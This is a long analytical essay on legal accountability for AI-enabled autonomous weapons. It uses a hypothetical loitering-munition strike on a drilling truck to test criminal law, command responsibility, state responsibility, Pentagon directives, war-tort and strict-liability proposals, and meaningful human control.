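Russia told the CCW's preparatory meeting in September 2026 that IHL is "fully applicable" to weapons that use AI, according to the United Nations transcript. The week before, Turkey had said that the references to control and human judgment in the expert group's report "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, Turkey also said that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on attacks, and that it would review new weapons only as far as its own obligations require.

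The United States was more cautious at the preparatory meeting. It wanted more time to elaborate how existing rules apply to these weapons, and proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they carry out their obligations. In asking for this, it conceded that the rules leave questions open, though it apparently hopes to settle them by interpretation. The United States has also argued that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians, in a 2018 government paper cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

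Lukas Filler makes the philosophical argument in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. The Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, part of the US Defense Department, published the chapter in 2026, but he speaks only for himself. He argues that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. When a cruise missile destroys a building, the intention belongs to the person who authorised the launch. His model is the captain of a warship. If the ship collides with another through negligence while she is asleep, the navy still removes her from command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her.

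Filler gives little weight to the objection that machine-learning models are opaque. People making decisions under fire are opaque too, he points out, and software can at least record what information it used. He also thinks that refusing to use AI can be wrong, because a commander who keeps to a familiar human process when a more precise system is available accepts avoidable deaths.

Filler says that an army may not use a system it cannot reliably understand in the conditions at hand, and that a commander who cannot explain when and why the system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate killing to it. Armies that followed this rule would give up many of the weapons with unpredictable effects that the ICRC wants to ban. The ICRC would enforce the limit through a treaty, whereas Filler relies on military education, testing and professional discipline.

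Filler is probably right that most gaps come from choices, but that does not show that existing law closes them, because institutions can keep choosing badly. He warns of a "moral car wash", in which leaders use layers of software to feel that a killing was technically authorised and nothing to do with them. He also describes how senior people can plead ignorance so that their subordinates take the blame. Whether the law prevents this depends on what each person knew.

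### A drilling truck in the search area

Suppose an army uses a loitering munition that searches for mobile missile launchers and attacks the first one it finds. One morning, over a farming district, its classifier misclassifies the folded mast of a truck-mounted drilling rig as a missile. The munition destroys the truck and kills four well-drillers. An inquiry later establishes the facts.

| | What they knew | What they did not know |
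|---|---|---|
| Operator, a sergeant | The search area and the two-hour limit that he had orders to enter | That the classifier had ever confused masts with missiles |
| Commander, a colonel | That an aid agency was drilling wells in the district, and that the weapon had hit a crane truck elsewhere two days earlier | The results of the supplier's tests |
| Developer, an engineer at the supplier | That the classifier had mistaken 3 out of 200 civilian vehicles with masts or booms for launchers | Where the army would use the weapon |
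| State, through its weapons office | The test results, which were in an annex, and that it had approved the weapon for use in empty desert | That the colonel was using it over farmland |

The test results give an error rate of 1.5 per cent. If the weapon examined 40 cranes, rigs and similar vehicles that morning, made its errors independently and found no real launcher first, the chance that it would attack at least one of them was

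1 − 0.985⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

or 45 per cent. Nobody made this calculation. The engineer and the weapons office had the error rate, and the colonel could have found out about the vehicles.

### Where criminal intent fails

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under the court's official list of elements for this crime, the accused must have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. More generally, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

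Neither the sergeant nor the colonel meets this test, because both believed the weapon would attack a launcher. Under Article 32, their mistake of fact is a defence because it means they lacked the required state of mind. The Statute also punishes attacks on military targets that cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but only if the accused knew the attack would cause it.

Now suppose that someone had shown the colonel the 45 per cent figure and she had launched the weapon anyway, hoping for the best. In common-law countries, consciously taking an unjustified risk is called recklessness. Many other legal systems have a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it. The colonel's conduct might well meet either standard, but whether that would be enough for a conviction depends on the court.

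ICC judges accepted *dolus eventualis* in 2007, in an early decision in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Other judges rejected it two years later in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, and the court's appeals judges have since described the standard as virtual certainty. A 45 per cent chance is far from certain, so on this reading the colonel would go free even though she knew the risk.

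Additional Protocol I uses a different word, making it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. Under that standard, prosecutors would have a serious case against a colonel who had seen the figure.

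The legal scholar Marta Bo examined this problem in a 2021 article on the ICC's crime of attacking civilians. She focused on risk-taking because people who deploy autonomous weapons are more likely to risk killing civilians than to want to kill them. The existence of a gap in criminal law therefore depends largely on whether the crime covers people who knowingly take such risks. If the ICC adopted the Yugoslav tribunal's reading, much of the gap for reckless commanders would close without a new treaty. But the court's list of elements is an obstacle because it requires an intention to attack civilians in particular.

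Even the broader standard would not help much on the original facts, because the colonel had not seen the figure. She knew about the crane truck and the wells, and a careful officer would have asked whether they were connected. If she never thought about it, she was negligent, but neither treaty makes a negligent attack a war crime.

Defenders of existing law have two good replies. First, a pilot who honestly mistakes a drilling truck for a launcher through a camera is not a war criminal either, and hardly anyone regards this as a scandal. Second, international crimes are only the most serious offences, and national military law also covers lesser ones. American courts martial, for example, can convict a soldier who negligently fails in her duties, so one could try the colonel for ignoring the report about the crane truck.

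The comparison with the pilot is weak because he makes his mistake in the moment, whereas the colonel's organisation arranged her ignorance in advance by putting the test results in an annex and not sending it to her. Prosecution under national law also depends on whether the state wants to try its own officers. Russia, Turkey and the United States, which oppose new rules or see little urgency in them, have not joined the ICC, although the court could still try their nationals for crimes on the territory of a member state.

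The engineer is even harder to prosecute. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is liable only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and here there may have been no crime. If she had hidden the three failures from the army, prosecutors might charge her with fraud, but she would then be punished for deceiving a customer and not for the four deaths.

### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

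Command responsibility seems more promising, because its mental standard is lower. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control, to suppress and report them where necessary, and to make sure their troops know the law. Article 86 makes a superior liable for failing to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish a subordinate's breach if she knew, or had information that should have enabled her to conclude, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it.

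Article 28 of the Rome Statute turns this into a test for the ICC. A military commander is criminally responsible if

- forces under her effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction,
- she knew or should have known that they were committing it or about to,
- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, and
- the crime resulted from her failure to control those forces properly.

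The colonel might satisfy the second and third conditions if the munition were a soldier. She had a report that it had hit a crane truck, she should have suspected that it would do something similar again, and she could have grounded it. But the drafters had human subordinates in mind, and *Mind the Gap* is right that a munition can neither commit a crime nor be punished for one. The sergeant is her subordinate, but he committed no crime either. Without a crime by a subordinate, the rule with the most suitable mental standard does not apply.

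Defenders can answer that command responsibility is the wrong doctrine for this case. The doctrine exists because soldiers make their own choices, and their commander would otherwise escape responsibility for them. A weapon makes no such choices, so the law should treat the colonel as the person who carried out the attack and judge her directly. Filler argues similarly that a commander who authorises a weapon to attack certain kinds of target within set limits has delegated the execution of the attack but not responsibility for it. This reasoning is sound up to a point, but judging the colonel directly brings back the stricter mental standard of Article 30, under which she is innocent.

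They can also point to the people around the weapon. If the colonel had told the sergeant about the crane truck and the 45 per cent, and the sergeant had launched anyway, he might be guilty of a crime under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard. If he were, the colonel would have failed to stop a subordinate's crime. This argument works when people in a unit know the risks and ignore them, but not when the relevant facts never reach the unit.

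A parliament could also pass a law extending the doctrine, so that a commander would answer for a weapon as she does for a soldier. That might be a sensible reform, but anyone who recommends it is no longer arguing that existing law suffices.

The doctrine is even less certain when the situation changes after launch. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a specific tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones search for them one by one. If the drones then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible, because the formation she approved as a target had broken up before the drones selected what to attack.

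The example of Filler's captain does not solve this problem, because she faces no criminal punishment. The navy takes away her ship, which requires neither proof of intent nor a guilty subordinate. In Bovens's terms, this can be accountability if a forum also questions her and judges her answers. The colonel could lose her command in the same way, and so could the general whose staff did not pass on the annex. The chain of command is therefore much better suited to this case than the criminal law. But the forum belongs to the same armed force as the people it would question, so it may prefer not to question them.

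### What the state owes

International law also holds states responsible for wrongful acts. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of soldiers and officials is attributable to their state even when they exceed their orders. The breach need not be intentional unless the particular obligation requires intent. The state must stop the breach if it is continuing and make full reparation. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do.

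In the drilling truck case, this route avoids the problem that each person had only part of the relevant knowledge. The weapons office knew the error rate and the colonel knew about the wells, but both were organs of the same state. The rule on precautions requires feasible checks on the target. It was obviously feasible to send the colonel the annex and to ask what the crane truck and the drilling rigs had in common. A claimant could argue that the state breached its obligation by doing neither, even if no individual deserved prison.

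The state could still defend itself. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaches the rule of distinction. If it does not, the claimant has to show that the precautions were inadequate, and the state holds the evidence for that, in the annex and the colonel's messages. The state might also argue that a weapon wrong about only 1.5 per cent of vehicles with masts was better than the state's pilots. That may be true, but it would not explain why the weapon was searching farmland.

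Traditionally, only another state can bring the claim, so the drillers' families must rely on their government. That government may be weak, may depend on the army that killed the drillers, or may itself have fired the weapon. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both consent, and courts in other countries generally cannot try a foreign state for what its forces did in combat.

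State responsibility fits the facts best because it covers the whole organisation, but it usually leaves the family dependent on a government's willingness to act. It also imposes no consequences on the people who made the mistakes. A minister who wanted to prevent a second accident would have to find out internally who decided not to send the colonel the annex.

The supplier that employs the engineer is not normally part of the state, so its mistakes are not automatically the state's. But the state decided to buy the weapon and approved it. Whether the supplier should also have to pay, even when it is not at fault, is a separate question from whether it broke existing law.

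### The Pentagon's directive

Besides the courts, defenders of existing law cite the procedures that armed forces follow before anyone fires a weapon. The best-known public example is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers design, testing, purchase and use. The directive requires appropriate human judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not steer it. The colonel and her sergeant probably met this standard when they set the area and the two-hour limit.

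The testing rules are more demanding. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for more input. The interface must show clearly what the weapon will do and what the operator has to do. If the system changes, for instance by learning from new data, testers must evaluate it again.

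Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or intended environment differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If the hypothetical army had followed this directive, it arguably should have sent its desert weapon back to these officials after adapting it for farmland, and the new review might have led one of them to read the annex.

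The directive is most useful for accountability because it ties the decision to field a weapon to a few senior offices, so investigators would know whom to summon. Those officials would find it hard to claim, as the sergeant can, that they only followed instructions.

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as are supervised systems that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Both defensive exemptions cover only systems that attack objects. Officials are supposed to document why a weapon is exempt.

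The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion appears to cover much decision-support software. An analyst's program that recommends a drilling truck as a target could contribute to the same four deaths without any of the senior reviewers having examined it.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and many needs are urgent in a war. Congress responded in its defence act for the 2026 financial year. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Pentagon must now notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, describing the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Part of the notice can be classified. An earlier act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States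 has approved and deployed.

Congress can learn about a weapon that skipped the review, but the public may not. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the process or to which weapons. This makes it hard to judge whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon. In 2023, Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies for these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, law and ethics.

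### Whether the 2023 version still stands

The 2023 version of the directive is apparently still in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version had become public by the beginning of December 2026.

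The Pentagon's silence is weak evidence here, because it has changed a related document without announcing it. In April it approved a revised doctrine on how American forces choose their targets, which became widely known only after Bloomberg saw a copy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, says the document foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the official described the present and the doctrine covers future systems.

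The doctrine also gives a reason to doubt that the existing rules are enough. It says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide them.

The June memorandum does not fill this gap. It says that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, and it requires systems to be reliable and controllable. Its passage on accountability keeps commanders and heads of agencies responsible at every level of command, but the obligations there concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The passage does not mention people like the drillers in a foreign farming district. The memorandum ends with the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

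Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would address the risks if the new version shortened testing, sped up fielding or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. A statute would last longer than a directive, which a new administration can order its officials to rewrite in three months.

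The Pentagon's policy toward its AI suppliers shows what relying on existing law can mean in practice. According to Arms Control Today, it adopted a policy of requiring them to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic, an AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive action against it. The Pentagon's position is defensible, since voters did not elect Anthropic to set military policy. But if suppliers may not add limits of their own, the limits on military use of their models depend on how clear the law is and how willing the government is to apply it to itself.

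### Voluntary promises between governments

The United States has also tried to spread some of its internal rules abroad without a treaty. In November 2023 the State Department issued a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, following a first version in February. Under the declaration, states should review the legality of new weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, train personnel, test systems, and be able to switch them off. Much of this closely resembles Directive 3000.09.

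The Congressional Research Service reports that 58 states had endorsed the declaration by 27 November 2024. They include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not Russia or China. The declaration is not binding, and no body checks compliance. If the army in the drilling case belonged to one of the 58, the families could cite the declaration to embarrass their opponents, but they could not sue under it.

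It does not give these allies a common standard for human involvement either. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the wordings. A 2024 British policy document requires "appropriate human oversight", while other British guidance refers to meaningful human control. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care and state that "clear human responsibility shall apply". In a joint operation, officers from two countries could each follow their own policy and still disagree about whether anyone had exercised enough judgement over a munition.

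A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. The third was in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, which affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encouraged clear chains of command. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China both declined to sign.

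## The case for liability without fault

The drillers' families would receive no money under any of these declarations. Under existing law, their government would have to bring the claim and show that the army had broken a rule. Supporters of liability without fault, which lawyers call strict liability, want to drop the need to show a broken rule, so that the state would have to pay simply because its weapon killed the drillers.

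Domestic law already imposes liability without fault for some dangerous activities. In many American states, a company whose blasting damages a neighbour's house has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The approach suits opaque models because a victim's family would not need to find out what the classifier had learned, or who knew about it. They would still have to show whose weapon it was and that it caused the death.

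### What armies pay now

Armed forces already pay for some of the harm they do to civilians, but mostly at their own discretion. *Collateral Damages* describes the two schemes the United States used in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Foreign Claims Act covers losses unrelated to combat, such as a collision with a military vehicle. Panels of officers assess these claims, and in the years after 2003 they awarded an average of $4,200 for a death. For harm in combat, the military can offer symbolic condolence payments, which nobody can claim as a right.

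*The costs of war* (Gregory, 2020) puts condolence payments to Afghans and Iraqis at more than $50 million over twenty years. The payments express sympathy without admitting fault, and critics have called them arbitrary, inconsistent and too low. Gregory argues that strategy increasingly shaped the programme as commanders realised how much civilian deaths were hurting their campaign. If so, the drillers' families could expect a payment if the army needed the district's goodwill, and perhaps nothing if it was about to leave.

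Victims have received more when a determined government pressed their claims. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the new Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting fault, to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. That was more than $200,000 for each death, or roughly 50 times the Foreign Claims Act average.

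*War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes a compensation plan for any civilian harmed by a state's military operations, similar to the one that covers civilian contractors. For eighty years, Congress has required employers or the government to compensate these contractors for deaths and injuries caused by the hazards of war. If a rocket kills a contractor and a shopkeeper in the same street, usually only the contractor's family has a right to compensation.

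### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving that injures a pedestrian, for which the law requires compensation. In 2016 Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed that international law should recognise "war torts" as well as war crimes. She defined a war tort as a serious violation of IHL for which a state is responsible. If an autonomous weapon committed the violation, the state that fielded it would have to pay compensation without proof of intent or carelessness, unless it could show that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

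The same attack could be both a war crime and a war tort. A colonel who deliberately sent a weapon to kill civilians would go to prison, and her state would also have to compensate the victims. If nobody had acted wilfully, the attack would be only a war tort. Crootof chose to make the state liable because it decides which weapons to buy and how to use them, and because it can afford to pay. She doubted that victims' governments would always sue, or that victims could afford to. Independent lawyers might therefore bring cases on victims' behalf before a special tribunal, much as prosecutors act for the public.

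This version had a gap, because it required a violation of IHL. Suppose the munition had found a real launcher and the explosion had killed four drillers working nearby. If the army could reasonably have regarded those deaths as proportionate, the attack was lawful and the families would get nothing. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) closes the gap by making states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts, and no longer limits the idea to autonomous weapons. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) compares the bodies that might handle claims, including tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds and domestic courts.

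The wider scheme would cost much more. Donilon and her colleagues estimate that more than 400,000 civilians died in the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, though the United States and its allies did not cause all of these deaths. If they had caused a tenth of them and paid $100,000 for each, the total would have been $4 billion, excluding any payments for injuries or destroyed homes. That is 80 times what Gregory says they spent on condolence payments, but less than one per cent of the Pentagon's annual budget.

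### "Killer pays"

Mauri (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, points out that the rules on precautions require only reasonable care. If an army takes that care and its autonomous weapon still hits the wrong target, the state has broken no rule and owes no reparation. This suggests that Crootof was too optimistic in originally thinking that states would only have to clarify the existing law of state responsibility for such weapons.

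Existing law covers cases where an army means to hit civilians, and cases where it overlooks a malfunction it should have discovered. The attack on the drilling truck is probably of the second kind, since the weapons office had the test results. But suppose the office had tested the classifier on thousands of vehicles with masts, found no errors and told the colonel everything, and the weapon had still attacked the truck. Mauri calls such a case a "false positive", and thinks it is the only kind that leaves a responsibility gap.

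Courts could try to fill this gap by demanding more care. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated the right to life because police had not confiscated a gunman's licensed weapon before he attacked a school, even though they had no warning of immediate danger. Mauri thinks courts could treat autonomous weapons similarly, but objects that this would stretch the law and would not reach states that don't accept the jurisdiction of such a court.

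Mauri prefers a new treaty based on the 1972 convention on damage from space objects. Under that convention, if a satellite falls on a farm, the state that launched it must pay for the damage whether or not it was at fault. If it hits another satellite, the claimant has to prove fault, because both operators took part in a risky activity and the farmer did not. His treaty would keep fault-based responsibility for errors that an army could have prevented, with demanding standards for testing, and add strict liability for false positives. He calls the principle "killer pays", after the environmental rule that the polluter pays.

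The space convention also shows that such a treaty might achieve little. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 came down in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada claimed and did not expressly accept liability under the convention. Mauri knows of hardly any other practice under the convention. Only states can use its claims procedure, so he wants victims of autonomous weapons to be able to apply directly to a claims commission or to have a remedy in domestic law.

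| | War crime | War tort (2016) | War tort (2022) | "Killer pays" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers liability? | A serious violation of IHL, committed wilfully | A serious violation of IHL by an autonomous weapon | Civilian harm in war, lawful or unlawful | An autonomous weapon's attack on a wrong target despite due care |
| Who answers for it? | An individual, usually in prison | The state, by paying | The state, by paying | The state, by paying |
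| Who brings the case? | A prosecutor | Independent lawyers for the victims | Depends on the body that states choose | Victims, if the treaty lets them |

### Testing longer or paying later

The economic argument for these schemes is that when a state has to compensate victims, their loss becomes a loss to the state too, which gives its army a reason to look for mistakes. Trading firms already have this reason, because their mistakes can lose them money.

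Suppose an army can field a new munition now or test it for another six months. The tests and the delay would cost it $30 million. It expects the munition to kill 60 civilians by mistake over its service life if it goes into use now, and 15 if the tests come first. If the state pays *L* for each death, its costs are

fielding now: 60 × *L*

testing first: $30 million + 15 × *L*

| Payment for each death | Cost of fielding now | Cost of testing first |
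|---|---|---|
| $4,200 | $252,000 | $30.1 million |
| $200,000 | $12 million | $33 million |
| $1 million | $60 million | $45 million |

Testing is cheaper only if *L* exceeds about $667,000. If payments were at the level of the Iranian settlement, an army that cared only about money would still field the munition now. The chance that families can collect matters just as much as the amount. If only half of them succeed, a payment of $1 million costs the state an average of $500,000 per death, and skipping the tests again saves money.

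Strict liability also affects how often the army uses the weapon. Under a fault-based rule, an army that had done the usual tests would owe nothing for the remaining 15 deaths, however unimportant the targets were. If it has to pay for those too, its generals have a reason to ask whether a doubtful target near a village is worth attacking.

However, the people who make these decisions have to bear the cost. In the United States, a central Treasury fund pays most court judgments against the government, so the agency at fault may lose nothing from its own budget. If the same fund paid for war torts, a general who skipped the tests would save $30 million, and the fund would pay the damages. Congress could instead charge the payments to the service that fired the weapon. The service would then have more reason to test, but also more reason to deny that civilians had died.

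### Whether the supplier should pay

The company that trained the classifier could also be made to pay, since it knows most about the model. Product liability law often makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. But the victim has to prove a defect, and a classifier that mistakes 1.5 per cent of civilian vehicles with masts for launchers may not count as defective if the army agreed to that error rate when buying it.

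American law gives military suppliers further protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter co-pilot sued the manufacturer after his son drowned in a crash at sea. The escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers only it knew about.

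These conditions fit a hatch better than a neural network, because nobody specifies a network's weights. If the army asked only for a classifier that found 95 launchers out of 100, it arguably never approved a precise specification of how the classifier should treat drilling rigs. The supplier could improve its position by getting the weapons office to sign off on the test results, including the annex. That would give the supplier a reason to disclose the results, although the office might sign without reading them.

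A second protection comes from a law that bars suits against the government over its forces' combat activities in wartime. Lower courts extended the bar to suits against contractors. When relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system, a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1992.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits in April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* summarises the facts. An employee of the contractor Fluor carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016, and a soldier he wounded sued the company for negligence. The court let the suit proceed by six votes to three. It held that state-law claims are barred only when the contractor's conduct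 can fairly count as the military's own, and Fluor had allegedly violated the military's instructions.

A supplier that delivered what the army had approved would probably keep its protection, but one that trained its classifier on data the contract had forbidden would look rather like Fluor. FBT Gibbons' *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield* notes that the court also distinguished Fluor's services contract from the equipment purchase in Boyle's case. A company that delivers a munition and then keeps updating its software provides both equipment and services, so lawyers will dispute how the distinction applies. The dissenting justices warned that such suits could require classified documents and the cross-examination of commanders, as Freshfields reports. A case about a targeting model seems likely to require both.

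Suppliers can try to pass the risk back to the government by raising their prices. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider what they charge. If a supplier expects $5 million in claims and adds that to its bid, a rival with a safer model can undercut it, so suppliers still have an incentive to make their models safer. That incentive largely disappears if the government promises to cover the claims, which American law allows for unusually hazardous risks.

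Under a better contract, the state would pay the family first, then recover the money from a supplier that had hidden or exaggerated its test results. The family would only have to identify the state, and the state could read the contract and the test reports.

### Payment as permission

Tort law often just puts a price on an act that criminal law would forbid, and a rich army may be happy to pay. At $200,000 a death, the army in the example would save $21 million by accepting 45 more civilian deaths. Mauri replies that paying would not release a state from its other duties. A state that skipped the tests because paying was cheaper would have failed to take due care, and ordinary state responsibility would apply.

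He is right about the law, but somebody would have to discover that the army had skipped the tests. Strict liability is attractive because outsiders can rarely discover this. A more practical reply is that civilian deaths already have a price, and it is close to zero. Even a compulsory payment too small to change the army's choice would leave the families better off than a voluntary payment of $4,200.

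A scheme limited to autonomous weapons could also discourage states from replacing more dangerous human crews. Suppose again that crews make five wrongful strikes in every 100 and the weapon makes three. A state that pays only for the weapon's three may save money by keeping the crews. It could also try to avoid paying by having an officer approve each target within seconds and then claiming that the weapon was not autonomous. Crootof's wider version avoids both problems because the payment does not depend on the kind of weapon. This seems a good reason to prefer it, despite the cost.

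The wider version could still distort how both sides fight. In *Avoid or compensate?*, Ronen expects strict liability for incidental harm to upset the balance of interests in the law of war. For instance, a weaker army might hide among civilians partly because its enemy would have to pay for hitting them.

### A court that will hear the claim

A right to payment is worth little if no court will enforce it. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, state immunity blocks most suits in foreign courts, and American judges have often dismissed claims for compensation as unsuitable for a court to decide. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, adds that the law of war "depersonalizes" compensation by treating an injury to a person as an injury to her state. Human rights law and investment law, by contrast, let the injured party bring a claim.

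States could therefore change the rules if they wanted to. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that legal theory does not require their near-total immunity and that the policy reasons for it are inadequate. Crootof thought states might accept a tribunal limited to autonomous weapons, since it would not expose them to other kinds of lawsuit. She warned that without such a tribunal, public anger after a disaster would push courts to stretch the criminal law.

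Her warning has not come true in comparable cases. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon called it an honest mistake, and nobody faced criminal charges. Mauri concedes that the states likely to use autonomous weapons first might refuse to join his treaty. A domestic scheme like the one Donilon and her colleagues propose may be more realistic, because a legislature could create it for its own forces without waiting for other states.

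### Money and blame

Human Rights Watch found that money alone does not express condemnation. War torts would leave room for it because Crootof did not intend them to replace war crimes, and wilful killers would still face trial. But Crootof (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, opposes making negligence a war crime. She thinks doing so would further discredit international criminal law and still leave many injured civilians without compensation.

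By contrast, *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) rejects strict liability and argues that judges should adapt the criminal law by recognising AI tools as "digital subordinates" or "digital co-perpetrators". This could supply the guilty subordinate that command responsibility requires and the drilling truck case lacks. But a prosecutor would presumably still have to prove that the colonel knew or should have known of the danger. After a true false positive, there would be no such fault to prove, and the families would get neither a conviction nor money.

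War torts have the opposite weakness, because they may give families compensation without accountability. The United States could settle with Iran partly because it did not have to admit fault, and Crootof expects other states to accept liability more readily if it carries no moral blame. But a state that does not have to admit fault may not explain the deaths either. Articles of War's *Compensation for Bereaved Families During Armed Conflict* uses the Troubles in Northern Ireland to argue that an opaque or unfair process gives families a further grievance. A tribunal could order the state to explain each death as well as pay compensation. The drillers' families might value the explanation more than the money, but the state would lose one of its main reasons to accept the tribunal.

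## The case for building control and traceability into the system

A tribunal can order a state to explain why its munition killed four well-drillers, but the state can comply only if somebody recorded the relevant facts at the time. The munition destroyed itself when it exploded, the supplier may since have replaced the classifier, and the colonel may not remember what she read that morning. Supporters of the fourth position, building control and traceability into the system, therefore want armies to prepare for accountability before any harm occurs.

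### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control" for years without a detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to turn it into conditions that engineers could design for. They don't think a person in the loop is enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to control anything.

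They call one of their conditions tracking. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an attack, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. For the classifier that looks for missile launchers, tracking means that

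- if it saw a launcher, in any of the conditions in which the army might use it, it would label the object a launcher, and
- if it saw anything else in those conditions, it would not.

A high score on test photographs doesn't show that a network recognizes its target, because it can score well by detecting the mud under the tanks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the wolves' photographs. They accept that people have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability, short of perfection, for each purpose. But the developers of the launcher classifier would have to test it on drilling rigs, cranes and fire engines, over sand, mud and crops, to learn whether it responds to launchers or just to masts.

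Even a classifier that passed would respond to only one of the colonel's reasons. She also has a reason to spare a launcher beside a school, which software with no label for schools can't take into account. The army could add a component that recognises schools, or keep the weapon away from them. Either would help satisfy the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to simplify the environment instead of improving the machine, as a city might by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. The weapons office did something similar when it approved the munition only for empty desert.

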